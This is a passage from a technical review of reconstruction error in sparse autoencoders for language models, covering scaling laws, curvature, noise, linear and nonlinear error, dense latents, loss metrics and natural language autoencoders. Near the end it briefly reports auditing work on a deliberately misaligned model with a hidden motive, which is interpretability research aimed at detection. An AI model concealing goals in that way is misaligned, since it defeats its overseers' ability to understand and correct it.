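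The value of α is just as uncertain. In two Gemma Scope dictionaries, the firing frequency of the latents falls with rank at slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 on logarithmic axes. Michaud and colleagues infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 from these slopes. But they define the slope as −(1 + α), which makes α about −0.3 or −0.4. α can't stay negative indefinitely as rank increases, because the average number of features per token would be infinite. The frequencies must therefore fall faster among rarer features than in the measured range, and those rarer features determine the exponent.

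They also consider taking α from language model scaling laws, where published exponents are 0.07 and 0.34, but call this highly speculative. They do not determine which regime real dictionaries are in.

A more direct check is to look for latents that point in almost the same direction, as many would if they tiled one manifold. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the 262,000-latent dictionary they examined closely, that neighbour was always dead.

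This is good evidence against dense tiling of circles and other simple shapes, but weak evidence about higher-dimensional manifolds, where even many latents would be far apart. If 1,000 latents were scattered over a seven-dimensional sphere, a typical one would be nearly 30° from its nearest neighbour, a cosine of about 0.87.

Bhalla and colleagues instead started from known manifolds and asked which latents respond to them. They trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, and analysed the dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only well after the number of latents had passed the number of dimensions the manifold spans. On the manifold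 of years, some latents fired for years with the same last digit, and others carried information about the decade.

Real dictionaries use more latents to represent manifolds than they need. Bhalla and colleagues call this *dilution*: many partly redundant latents overlap, rather than dividing the manifold into separate patches. The harmful regime would also require the number of latents per manifold to keep growing with dictionary size, which their averages over architectures don't test.

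The latents that shared a manifold did not reliably have similar decoder directions either. Firing together was a better sign that latents shared a manifold, which is another reason to be careful with the cosine test.

### Curvature measured across 68 layers

Gao and colleagues fitted the GPT-4 formula at a single layer. Zaher and colleagues study why the width exponent differs from layer to layer, using the 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries, which cover the residual stream at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 of Gemma 2 9B. They propose that the shape of the activations causes the differences.

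The analysis has two stages. First, they fit the GPT-4 formula without its floor at each layer and read off the width exponent, mostly at *k* = 50. Second, they use linear regression to predict this exponent from measurements of each layer's activations, taken from different documents than the ones used to measure the error. There are four measurements:

- **Intrinsic dimension**, from the two-nearest-neighbour estimator.
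- **Multi-scale curvature.** They fit a flat piece to the 30 nearest neighbours of an activation and record the share of variance outside it. They repeat this with 200 neighbours and take the increase. On a flat surface there should be none.
- **Tangent variation**, the angle between flat pieces fitted at neighbouring points.
- **Heterogeneity**, the variation of the estimated intrinsic dimension within a neighbourhood.

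Layers with higher curvature had smaller exponents, and multi-scale curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation between layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model.

Smooth functions of depth fit the exponents just as well, since both geometry and exponents change gradually through the network. Zaher and colleagues therefore divided the layers into four blocks of adjacent layers, fitted each predictor on three blocks and tested it on the fourth. They also left the layers next to the test block out of the fit. The table shows *R*², the share of the variation that a predictor accounts for. A negative value means the predictor does worse than guessing the average.

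| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, all layers | 9B, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic function of depth | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

A regression fitted on one model also predicted the other's exponents, with an *R*² of at least 0.92 in both directions.

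The relationship is clearly real, but depth is an easy baseline to beat, because polynomials extrapolate badly and the geometric measures come from the test layers themselves. A fairer comparison would be with another property measured at each layer, such as the spread of variance over principal components. When Zaher and colleagues first removed the smooth trend with depth, geometry no longer predicted what was left, and depth didn't predict what geometry left unexplained. So the evidence comes from a few broad rises and falls through the network, not from 68 independent layers.

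The measure of curvature could be high even when no features are curved. Suppose that the activations are sums of a few fixed directions. The 30 nearest neighbours of an activation may mostly use the same directions, while the 200 nearest include activations that use others. The share of variance outside the fitted piece would then probably rise as the neighbourhood grows, and the data would look curved. A layer with many features in many combinations could therefore score high on curvature for the same reason given in the rare-features explanation.

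### The experiment on synthetic surfaces

In the Gemma layers, the four geometric measures rise and fall together. The two curvature measures have a correlation of 0.98. To separate dimension from curvature, Zaher and colleagues generated 150 surfaces in 128 dimensions:

$$x(z)=Uz+\frac{a}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{256}v_j\cos(w_j\cdot z+\varphi_j).$$

Here *z* is a random point in an *m*-dimensional cube, with *m* between 4 and 16. The first term places the cube in a flat subspace, and the second bends it along random directions $v_j$. *a* controls how much the cube bends, and 13 of the surfaces have *a* = 0. TopK autoencoders with *k* = 32 and between 256 and 4,096 latents were trained on each surface, using the same stopping rule at every width.

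For the curved surfaces with *m* of at least 7, intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature for 9%. Curvature accounted for 51% of the variation in the error that remained at 4,096 latents, and intrinsic dimension for 23%. The autoencoders reconstructed the flat surfaces with an error below 0.002%.

The flat surfaces are a weak control. A flat surface of dimension 16 needs at most 16 active latents at a time, and the autoencoder can use up to 32 (*k* = 32), so the low error on these surfaces doesn't show that flat data are easy to reconstruct in general.

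A more useful control would also use flat data, but data that are too complex for the dictionary, such as sparse sums drawn from more directions than the dictionary has latents. These data would leave a considerable error even though they have no curved pieces. Without this control, the experiment shows that curvature *can* raise the error, but not whether it is the main cause in a language model.

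### Whether curvature leaves a true floor

Zaher and colleagues argue that the error from curvature never disappears at fixed *k*, even with infinitely many latents, because *k* latents span only a flat piece. In their conclusion, however, they leave the infinite-width limit open. This caution is right, because a wider dictionary can use a different flat piece for each small patch of the surface.

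A rough calculation shows what happens. On a patch of radius *r*, a surface with curvature κ departs from its flat approximation by about κ*r*²/2, so the squared error is proportional to κ²*r*⁴. Covering a surface of dimension *m* takes a number of patches proportional to $r^{-m}$. If the number of patches grows in proportion to the width, then

$$\text{error}\;\propto\;\kappa^2\,n^{-4/m}.$$

The intrinsic dimension *m* determines how fast the error falls, and the curvature multiplies the error by a constant. *Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats* (Canas, Poggio and Rosasco, 2012) proves bounds on the error of approximating a surface with points and with flat pieces. The exponent is 4/*m* for flat pieces but only 2/*m* for points. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) also uses the exponent 4/*m* in its explanation of the power laws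 of neural networks in general.

This formula predicts the main result of the synthetic experiment without assuming an error floor. If two surfaces have the same dimension, the more curved one has a larger error at 4,096 latents because its constant is larger. Zaher and colleagues use the error at the largest width as a stand-in for the floor, but they are careful not to equate the two.

In practice the difference may hardly matter. For *m* = 20 the exponent is 0.2, so halving the error takes 32 times as many patches. Limited training data can also stop the improvement early. Canas and colleagues give the example of two random samples from a unit sphere in about 100 dimensions. One point halfway between them gives an expected squared error of 1.5 on new data, while two points placed on the samples give 2.

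The evidence for floors in Gemma comes from six layers, three in each of two models, that have enough dictionary widths to fit a floor. Within each model, the three layers have the same order whether ranked by floor, intrinsic dimension or curvature. Three layers would match a given order by chance one time in six, so agreement in both models would happen by chance about one time in 36. Because dimension and curvature give the same ranking, the six floors can't show which of the two matters.

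The fitted exponents don't fit the proposed division of labour very well either. Once the law includes a floor, the three exponents in the 2B model are nearly equal, although the intrinsic dimension differs between the layers. If intrinsic dimension set the rate, they should differ too. (In the 9B model, the layer with the highest dimension does have the smallest exponent.)

Without a floor, the 2B exponents are 0.12 to 0.23. The intrinsic dimension *m* at the six layers is about 15 to 26, so 4/*m* is 0.15 to 0.27. The overlap between these ranges may be a coincidence, since real activations are hardly one smooth surface, but the exponents are at least compatible with slow improvement and no floor.

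### Unstructured noise

Gao and colleagues suggested a different reason for the floor in the GPT-4 formula. Activations may consist of components with different amounts of structure, and at the extreme, some may be Gaussian noise. To test how well a dictionary reconstructs noise, they trained TopK autoencoders with *k* = 32 on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions. The error fell with dictionary width with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 activations of the same dimension. Doubling the width therefore removed about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on activations.

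Noise is hard to reconstruct because doubling the width adds only 32 bits to the code, or 0.04 bits per dimension. The rate-distortion limit for Gaussian data therefore restricts even an ideal code to an exponent of 2*k*/*d*, or 0.083. The exponent would be smaller for a model with more dimensions.

A component that shrinks this slowly is easy to mistake for a constant floor. If noise contributes 20 percentage points of unexplained variance at 2,048 latents and falls with an exponent of 0.04, it still contributes 17 points at 131,072 latents and 14 at 16.8 million.

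The test shows that noise *would* bend the curve, but not that activations contain noise. A language model computes its activations from the text, with no random component, so "noise" can only mean a component with no structure that a sparse dictionary can capture. A sum of thousands of weak features would look much the same, because such sums are nearly Gaussian, so the noise explanation partly overlaps with the one based on rare features. It also overlaps with the geometric explanation, since Zaher and colleagues treat Gaussian noise as the limiting case of a flat surface whose intrinsic dimension equals *d*.

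### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most informative evidence would be where the error remains and what the new latents do, rather than another fit to the total error.

| Explanation | Where the error remains | What new latents do | Effect of a nonlinear decoder on the same code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare features | tokens with rare content | respond to content that had no latent | small |
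| Tiling | tokens with rare content | divide up features that already have latents | small |
| Curvature | common curved features | divide up curved features | lower error |
| Noise | nearly all tokens | fit chance patterns | none |

Tiling and curvature would produce similar latents, but the error should appear in different places. If tiling is the problem, the dictionary reconstructs common manifolds well and rare features badly. If curvature is the problem, the error is on the manifolds and is largest at points that fall between the flat pieces. A nonlinear decoder could bend its output to follow the manifold, but it couldn't restore a feature that the code leaves out.

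Comparing training runs is of limited use for distinguishing latents that fit noise from latents that tile a manifold, because both should differ from run to run. Bhalla and colleagues point out that the tiling latents should differ because there are many equally good ways to divide up a manifold.

In the stitching experiments on GPT-2, fewer than half of the wider dictionary's latents counted as novel. This partial result suggests that, at least at small widths, widening a dictionary adds some new features and splits some existing ones.

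*Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports a test on a toy network with 64 hidden neurons, trained on three simple parity tasks to limit the number of meaningful features. As the dictionary widened, the number of features it used levelled off under a moderate sparsity penalty, but under a very weak penalty it kept growing up to the widest dictionary, 16 times the size of the hidden layer. The sparsity setting alone can therefore determine whether a dictionary keeps subdividing features, so a comparison across widths should cover several settings.

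For real models, the simplest test may be to choose a known manifold, such as years, and count the latents that respond to it at each width. The count should soon level off if the rare-features explanation is right, but keep growing if the latents are tiling the manifold. Gemma Scope includes dictionaries of up to seven widths at three layers of each model, so the test wouldn't require training new ones, although the widest had too little training for a clean test.

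## What the leftover error contains and does

Some researchers have studied the error vector itself, $e=x-\hat x$, instead of fitting curves to the total error. Papers often call it the "dark matter" of sparse autoencoders, though the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they use the name for several different quantities. Some researchers try to predict the error from the activation, and others run the network without it.

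### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used linear regression on activations to predict the errors of public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations and tested them on the rest. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text because dictionaries reconstruct early tokens more easily.

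One regression predicts the whole error vector as *Bx* plus a constant, where *B* is a *d* × *d* matrix. It explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. The share was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more latents active.

The other regression predicts only the squared length of the error. It explained 70 to 95% of the variance for most dictionaries, but less in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation, the number of active latents or the model's loss on the token, did much worse. (In the first few layers, knowing which token it was worked best.)

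The vector regression splits the error into a *linear* part, *Bx*, and a *nonlinear* part, *e* − *Bx*. As a share of the total variance of the activations, the nonlinear part is

$$U_{\text{nonlinear}}=U_{\text{total}}\,(1-R^2).$$

For example, if a dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and a linear regression predicts half of that error, the nonlinear part is 15% of the total variance. If a wider dictionary leaves 24% unexplained and the regression predicts 37.5% of that error, the nonlinear part is still 15%.

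In middle layers of both Gemma models, Engels and colleagues found that widening the dictionary at fixed sparsity reduced the linear part of the error but left the nonlinear part almost constant, even on individual tokens. Allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear part. In other layers, the nonlinear part also fell somewhat with width, though few dictionaries were available there.

If the trend continued, wider dictionaries would never remove the nonlinear part of the error. The fitted error floor was higher than this nonlinear part, so some linear error would also remain at any width. However, this conclusion depends on extrapolation, which is fragile for all such floors.

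### What linear predictability shows

When a dictionary has no latent for a direction, a linear map can predict the resulting error from the activation. Suppose a dictionary copies the first two coordinates of every activation but has no latent for the third. For the activation (4, 3, 1), the error is (0, 0, 1). A matrix that keeps only the third coordinate predicts the error exactly for every activation. If an encoder instead misses a feature whenever the feature is weak, the error depends on a threshold, so a linear map can predict only part of it.

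However, the error can be linear without any missing features. PCA is the clearest case because its error is the projection of the centred activation onto the discarded directions, so the regression would explain 100% of it even if the data were pure Gaussian noise. The same goes for any dense component of the activations that occupies its own subspace.

Shrinkage is another possible cause. If every reconstruction were 0.9*x*, the error would be 0.1*x*, which is linear in *x*. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short. Uniform shrinkage would give a cosine similarity of 1 between the predicted error and the activation, but Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5. This result doesn't rule out shrinkage that varies between directions.

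Missing features can also produce *nonlinear* error, because of superposition. Suppose that features have random directions and far outnumber the dimensions. A dictionary lacks the features that hold a share *f* of the variance and copies the others perfectly. The activation and the error then both vary about equally in every direction, and the best linear prediction of the error is simply *f* times the centred activation. This explains a share *f* of the error and leaves

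$$U_{\text{nonlinear}}=f(1-f).$$

With *f* = 0.3, 21% of the total variance looks like nonlinear error, although the dictionary's only fault is that it lacks features.

Engels and colleagues ran into this problem in a simulation with 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. As they removed more features, the estimated nonlinear error followed a parabola instead of staying at zero. The formula above also gives a parabola and probably explains theirs.

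The method did much better on more realistic data. This test used a dictionary's reconstructions as the activations, so every feature was known, and passed them through the same dictionary with some latents removed. Adding noise to the activations raised the estimate of the dense component (correlation 0.98), and adding noise to the reconstructions raised the nonlinear part (correlation 0.90). These results support splitting the error this way for data built from learned latents, but real activations may contain features unlike those the dictionary found.

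Random superposition alone also doesn't easily explain why the nonlinear part stays nearly constant. If the missing share fell from 30% to 20%, the nonlinear part would drop from 21% to 16% under the formula.

### Tests of the two parts

If the two parts have different origins, a new sparse autoencoder should explain more of the linear part than of the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues trained one on each part of the error from a 16,000-latent autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, where the two parts were about equally large. The new autoencoders left 54% of the linear part and 59% of the nonlinear part unexplained. Latents from the linear part also scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability. Both differences fit the prediction but are small, and the nonlinear part evidently has some structure too, since the autoencoder trained on it explained 41% of it.

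Engels and colleagues also tested how well a linear function of the activation predicts the squared length of each part. If a vector is a sum of perpendicular features, each either absent or present at a fixed strength, every feature adds a fixed amount to the squared length, so the prediction is exact. The prediction was notably worse for the nonlinear part than for the linear part. It was almost perfect for the activation itself, which they find reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis. But it can also be accurate for a Gaussian cloud with no features, if the cloud lies far from the origin. If the squared length of the cloud's mean is nine times its total variance, a linear function predicts 95% of the variation in squared length.

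*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) gives some independent support for the split. It compares Gemma Scope with dictionaries trained only on clinical text. The specialised dictionaries left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. This would be expected if the linear part contains directions that the general dictionaries have no room for.

Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part of the error consists mostly of errors that the autoencoder introduces itself, such as wrong strengths for the active latents. To test whether the encoder was responsible, they kept the dictionary fixed and searched for a better code for each activation, with the same number of active latents. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. The amortisation gap, which is the error caused by the encoder not finding the best code, therefore seems to explain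 little of the nonlinear part, though the greedy search may not have closed the gap completely. If the autoencoder does introduce the nonlinear error, the decoder directions are probably the cause.

Reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream, and of the attention and MLP outputs added to it, predicted somewhat more, each between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear part of the error. The layer's own reconstruction predicted 50%, partly because the nonlinear part is what remains after subtracting that reconstruction.

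### Hard tokens stay hard

Wide and narrow dictionaries mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly. Engels and colleagues compared pairs of dictionaries with similar sparsity for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They predicted each token's squared error under the wider dictionary by multiplying its error under the narrower one by a single constant. The predictions were accurate, though less so when the widths were far apart. Adding the size of the nonlinear part of the error as a second predictor reduced the unexplained variation by up to 5%.

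This is useful in practice because a narrow dictionary takes less compute to train and can be used to predict where a wide one will do badly. It also bears on the rare-features explanation of slow scaling, in which new latents mainly cover content that had none before. If that were right, the error should drop sharply on tokens with that content and stay the same elsewhere, which would change how the tokens rank by error. The observed pattern suggests that such drops account for a modest share of the error. Still, a token with far more than *k* features would be hard to reconstruct at any width, even if the dictionary had a latent for each feature.

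### Dense latents

Part of the difficulty may be that some information is present on most tokens, which makes it a poor fit for a sparse code. Most latents are active on a tiny fraction of tokens, but in some dictionaries many are active on 10 to 50% of tokens. Researchers had wondered whether these *dense latents* were an artifact of training.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents reflect something in the activations, using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a dictionary, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equally large set of ordinary latents, the dense latents came back. Longer training did not get rid of the dense latents either,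 so they reflect something in the activations.

Many dense latents form pairs with nearly opposite directions, one for the positive and one for the negative side of a line. Sun and colleagues identified what some dense latents track:

- the position of a token within its sentence, paragraph or text
- whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, as opposed to a function word
- the first letter of the next token, in the last layer
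- how uncertain the model's prediction is
- the first principal component
- which of the ideas in the current text is active

The last kind of latent is unusual because its meaning depends on the text. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues pushed the model along such directions, its continuations moved towards the matching idea from the same passage. A language model judge found 2 to 5% of the continuations unclear when it compared them with examples from that passage, but 53 to 80% when it compared them with examples from other texts.

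Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The subspace-removal experiment can't distinguish such mixtures from real dense features, because removing the subspace would eliminate both.

Dense information adds to the error at fixed sparsity because it takes up active latents that could describe something else. The clearest example is the first principal component in models with massive activations. Delisle and Tan found that on tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in dictionaries for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B had directions partly aligned with this component. In Qwen, 27 did even on ordinary tokens.

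They then passed the component around the autoencoder as a separate exact number and trained the dictionary on the rest. The unexplained variance outside the component fell from 33% to 22% in Qwen, and by 1 to 5% in relative terms in the eight other models. Almost all of Qwen's gain remained when they cut the dictionary to 63 active latents to compensate for the extra number. Engels and colleagues suggest a similar dense channel with several dimensions.

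Another option is to forbid dense latents. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) added a penalty that eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. The activations still contain the underlying directions, so their content must go into sparser latents or the error.

### Running the network on reconstructions

To measure how much the error affects the network, researchers run the model on ordinary text and replace every token's activation at one layer with its reconstruction, which the later layers then use as input. They compare the resulting *cross-entropy loss* with the model's normal loss. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln *p*, in nats, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

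Many papers convert the loss into a score. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* defines it as

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with reconstructions, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation.

Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page about one Gemma Scope dictionary, lists a normal loss of 2.94, a loss of 3.05 when reconstructions replace the activations, and a loss of 12.44 when zeros do. The score is therefore 9.39/9.50, or 99%, although the dictionary explains only 75% of the variance. The score is so high because the zeros make the model predict about as badly as guessing uniformly among Gemma's 256,000 tokens, which would give a loss of 12.45. A reconstruction that raised the loss by a full nat would still score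 89%.

The same reconstruction error can seem small or large depending on how it is expressed. Gao and colleagues report that a GPT-4 dictionary with 16 million latents recovers 98.2% of the loss, but that GPT-4 running on its reconstructions has the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Both can be true. Suppose, for illustration, that replacing the activations with zeros raises GPT-4's loss by 10 nats. A score of 98.2% then means that replacing them with reconstructions raises it by 0.18 nats. Suppose also that the normal loss is 1.5 nats and falls with training compute *C* as $C^{-0.05}$. Cutting compute to a tenth would then raise the loss by 12%, which is also 0.18 nats.

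Gao and colleagues prefer the compute figure. It is more informative than the score, whose baseline is a model with a layer of zeros, which nobody would use. But the compute figure makes small errors look large, because loss falls so slowly with compute. Under the same assumptions, a rise in loss of only 0.02 nats, which gives a score of 99.8%, would correspond to losing almost a quarter of the compute.

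### Values for newer dictionaries

In 2026, Delisle and Tan measured the rise in loss in nine models, using the same recipe for each: four times as many latents as dimensions, with 64 active latents. The table lists seven of the models by unexplained variance outside the first principal component.

| Model | Unexplained variance | Rise in loss (nats) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 11% | 0.176 | 19% |
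| GPT-2 | 14% | 0.081 | 8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21% | 0.089 | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 0.080 | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 0.089 | 9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28% | 0.238 | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33% | 0.115 | 12% |

Unexplained variance is a poor guide to the rise in loss when comparing different models. Pythia-70M, for example, has the smallest error but the second-largest rise in loss. Unexplained variance is a better guide within a single model. Gao and colleagues found that the rise in loss followed a clean power law in the squared error when they varied only the width, but this relation did not hold when they changed the number of active latents after training.

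For Qwen, passing the first principal component around the autoencoder cut the rise from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. In the other models, it cut the rise by between 1 and 11%.

How much the leftover error harms the model also depends on which activations the dictionary reconstructs. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues found similar unexplained variance for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. But they found that loss consistently rose more when the dictionary reconstructed the residual stream, which is the only route from earlier layers to later ones.

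*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports reconstructions that lower the loss below its normal value. The method uses the next token as a target when selecting which layer to reconstruct, which could have leaked the answer. However, the loss was still 0.206 below normal when the selection used the model's own most likely prediction instead. By the formula above, such a dictionary recovers more than 100% of the loss. An exact copy would recover 100%, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a faithful copy, though the effect may be useful.

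A stricter measure is the *KL divergence* between the model's predictions with and without the replacement, which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. It detects changes in the other tokens' probabilities even when the correct token's probability stays the same.

### Whether the errors are unusually harmful

In 2024 Wes Gurnee compared reconstructions from GPT-2 dictionaries with random points at the same distance from the original activation. Measured by KL divergence, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they seemed to lie in directions the model is especially sensitive to.

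The comparison depends on how the random points are chosen. Gurnee drew their directions uniformly from all 768 dimensions. GPT-2's activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so a uniform perturbation mainly changes an activation in ways that rarely occur and may have little effect on later layers. A dictionary's error, by contrast, is a missing or distorted piece of a real activation.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with more realistic perturbations. Each perturbation was the difference between two activations from unrelated places in the text, or between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, scaled to the length of the error. Earlier work had moved each activation towards another one, which partly erases the original activation, and this erasure has a large effect of its own.

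Most of the gap disappeared with the new baselines. At layer 6, dictionaries with different sparsities changed the predictions about as much as the random vectors with realistic covariance did. The two matched less closely at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why the layers differ.

The reply removes most of the evidence that the errors are unusually harmful, but it does not change how much harm they do. If the linear representation hypothesis is right, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of feature changes, so a dictionary's error does about as much damage as randomly changing some features by the same total amount.

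The effect of the leftover error may depend on more than its size and direction. Real activations sit on a kind of plateau, where small perturbations barely affect the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no such plateaus around artificial activations built from latents, even after matching some of the statistics of real ones. A reconstruction is also a sum of latents, so later layers might process it differently from a real activation that is just as far from the original.

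*End-to-end* autoencoders show most clearly that a large squared error can do little harm. They are trained to preserve the model's predictions, sometimes with no penalty on reconstruction error. Lee and Heimersheim confirm that these autoencoders' errors are large but have little effect on GPT-2's predictions. When they extended the errors beyond a length of about 50, however, the effect rose steeply. For comparison, two typical activations in that layer are about 82 apart. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries on a mixture of the two objectives, reducing reconstruction error and preserving the model's predictions.

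### Information in the error

To find out which part of the error increases the model's loss, Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slightly larger effect from the linear part. The nonlinear part therefore affects the model's performance, even if it contains few missing features.

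Experiments on a specific task suggest that the error contains usable information. When researchers trace a *circuit*, the set of latents that produces some behaviour, they usually include the error at each layer as an extra unlabelled component, because the latents alone don't add up to the activation. The blog post *what is the functional role of sae errors* examines such a circuit in Gemma 2 2B, for choosing the verb form after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate". Replacing the residual-stream errors with their averages damaged the circuit much more than doing the same to the attention and MLP errors. Copying errors from a matching sentence that needs the other verb form pushed the model towards that form, so the errors carried information about the particular sentence.

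The post suggests that the errors hold intermediate steps of a computation spread over several layers, which a single-layer dictionary might represent badly. A commenter proposed copying the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. If only the nonlinear part mattered, restoring the error might help merely because it gives later layers a realistic activation. An effect of the linear part would fit better with the dictionary missing some directions, perhaps ones that contribute too little variance to get latents.

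## Text as the bottleneck

An autoencoder's code can also be English text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this design, the *natural language autoencoder*, in May 2026. One language model, the *verbalizer*, turns an activation into a short text, and another, the *reconstructor*, turns the text back into an activation. A person can read the text without first working out what each latent stands for.

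Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer is prompted to describe a vector, and the rescaled activation replaces one token's embedding in that prompt. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the text, and a learned matrix and constant vector turn its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

### Training the two models

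A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the language model produces nonsense, because the model has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They gave snippets of text to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it to summarize the four or five features that a language model would rely on to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce this summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this training, explained variance is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

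The two models then train together on new activations. The reconstructor trains by ordinary regression, with the verbalizer's texts as inputs and the original activations as targets.

The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through the choice of a word. Its reward is the negative squared error, $-\|x-\hat x\|^2$. For the open models, the researchers sample several texts for the same activation and compare their rewards. If four texts give squared errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the update makes the last text more likely and the first less likely. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) sampled eight texts for each of 256 activations per step, or about a million texts over 500 steps.

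This reward doesn't require the text to be readable, so a *KL penalty* lowers the reward as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those it had after the supervised start. In early experiments without that start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though the explained variance increased.

Training raises the explained variance to between 0.6 and 0.8. It grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. For Gemma-3-27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

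*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that explained variance increased with model size across the four open models with released autoencoders. Fixed-width sparse dictionaries did worse on larger models, but here the encoder and decoder grow with the model. The pattern isn't universal, since the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller Claude models, though the training budgets differed.

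These studies don't report a sparse dictionary's error on the same activations with the same measure, so they can't show whether text or a sparse dictionary reconstructs activations better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both at one layer of a deliberately misaligned model, but compared them by how much each helped an automated auditor find the model's hidden motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with the text autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, while those without it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

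### How much a text can hold

A text code is a sequence of discrete tokens whose length can vary, so it has no fixed width. In the Claude autoencoders it stays under 500 tokens. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, like that of Gemma 2, each token can carry at most log₂ 256,000 ≈ 18 bits, so 500 tokens can carry at most about 9,000 bits. Allowing shorter texts adds almost nothing to this limit, because nearly all possible texts have the maximum length. For comparison, 4,096 coordinates at 16 bits each take 65,536 bits.

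To use all 9,000 bits, the verbalizer would have to choose every token with equal probability, whatever came before it, and the result would be gibberish. English is much more predictable. Gemma-2-2B's normal loss of 2.94 nats per token corresponds to 4.2 bits, which gives a rough estimate for readable text:

| Length | Any sequence of tokens | Readable English |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 9,000 bits | 2,100 bits |
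| 150 tokens | 2,700 bits | 640 bits |
| 12 tokens | 216 bits | 51 bits |

Bazzani and Mossing capped their texts at 150 tokens. By this estimate, a 150-token text holds about as much information as a sparse code with 32 of 131,072 latents active, which takes 554 bits.

Even the estimate for English is too high, because some of the information in the text is unrelated to the activation. The verbalizer samples its words at random, so one activation can produce many different texts, and the differences between them carry no information about the activation. The reconstructor also makes little use of the exact wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing a text, translating it into French or shuffling its points lowered the explained variance only slightly. The order of five points could carry almost 7 bits, but the autoencoder uses little of this capacity.

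There is some evidence on how the error depends on text length. *NLA explanations can be shortened*, a LessWrong post, describes verbalizers trained with a penalty on long texts. Their explained variance stayed fairly good as the texts got shorter, but large penalties pushed it below that of the supervised starting point. The post doesn't establish how much of the shortening came from terser wording and how much from dropping unneeded information. Shortening texts after training does more damage. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues condensed finished texts to two or three sentences, the explained variance fell substantially, probably because the verbalizer had not learned to fit the most useful content into so few words.

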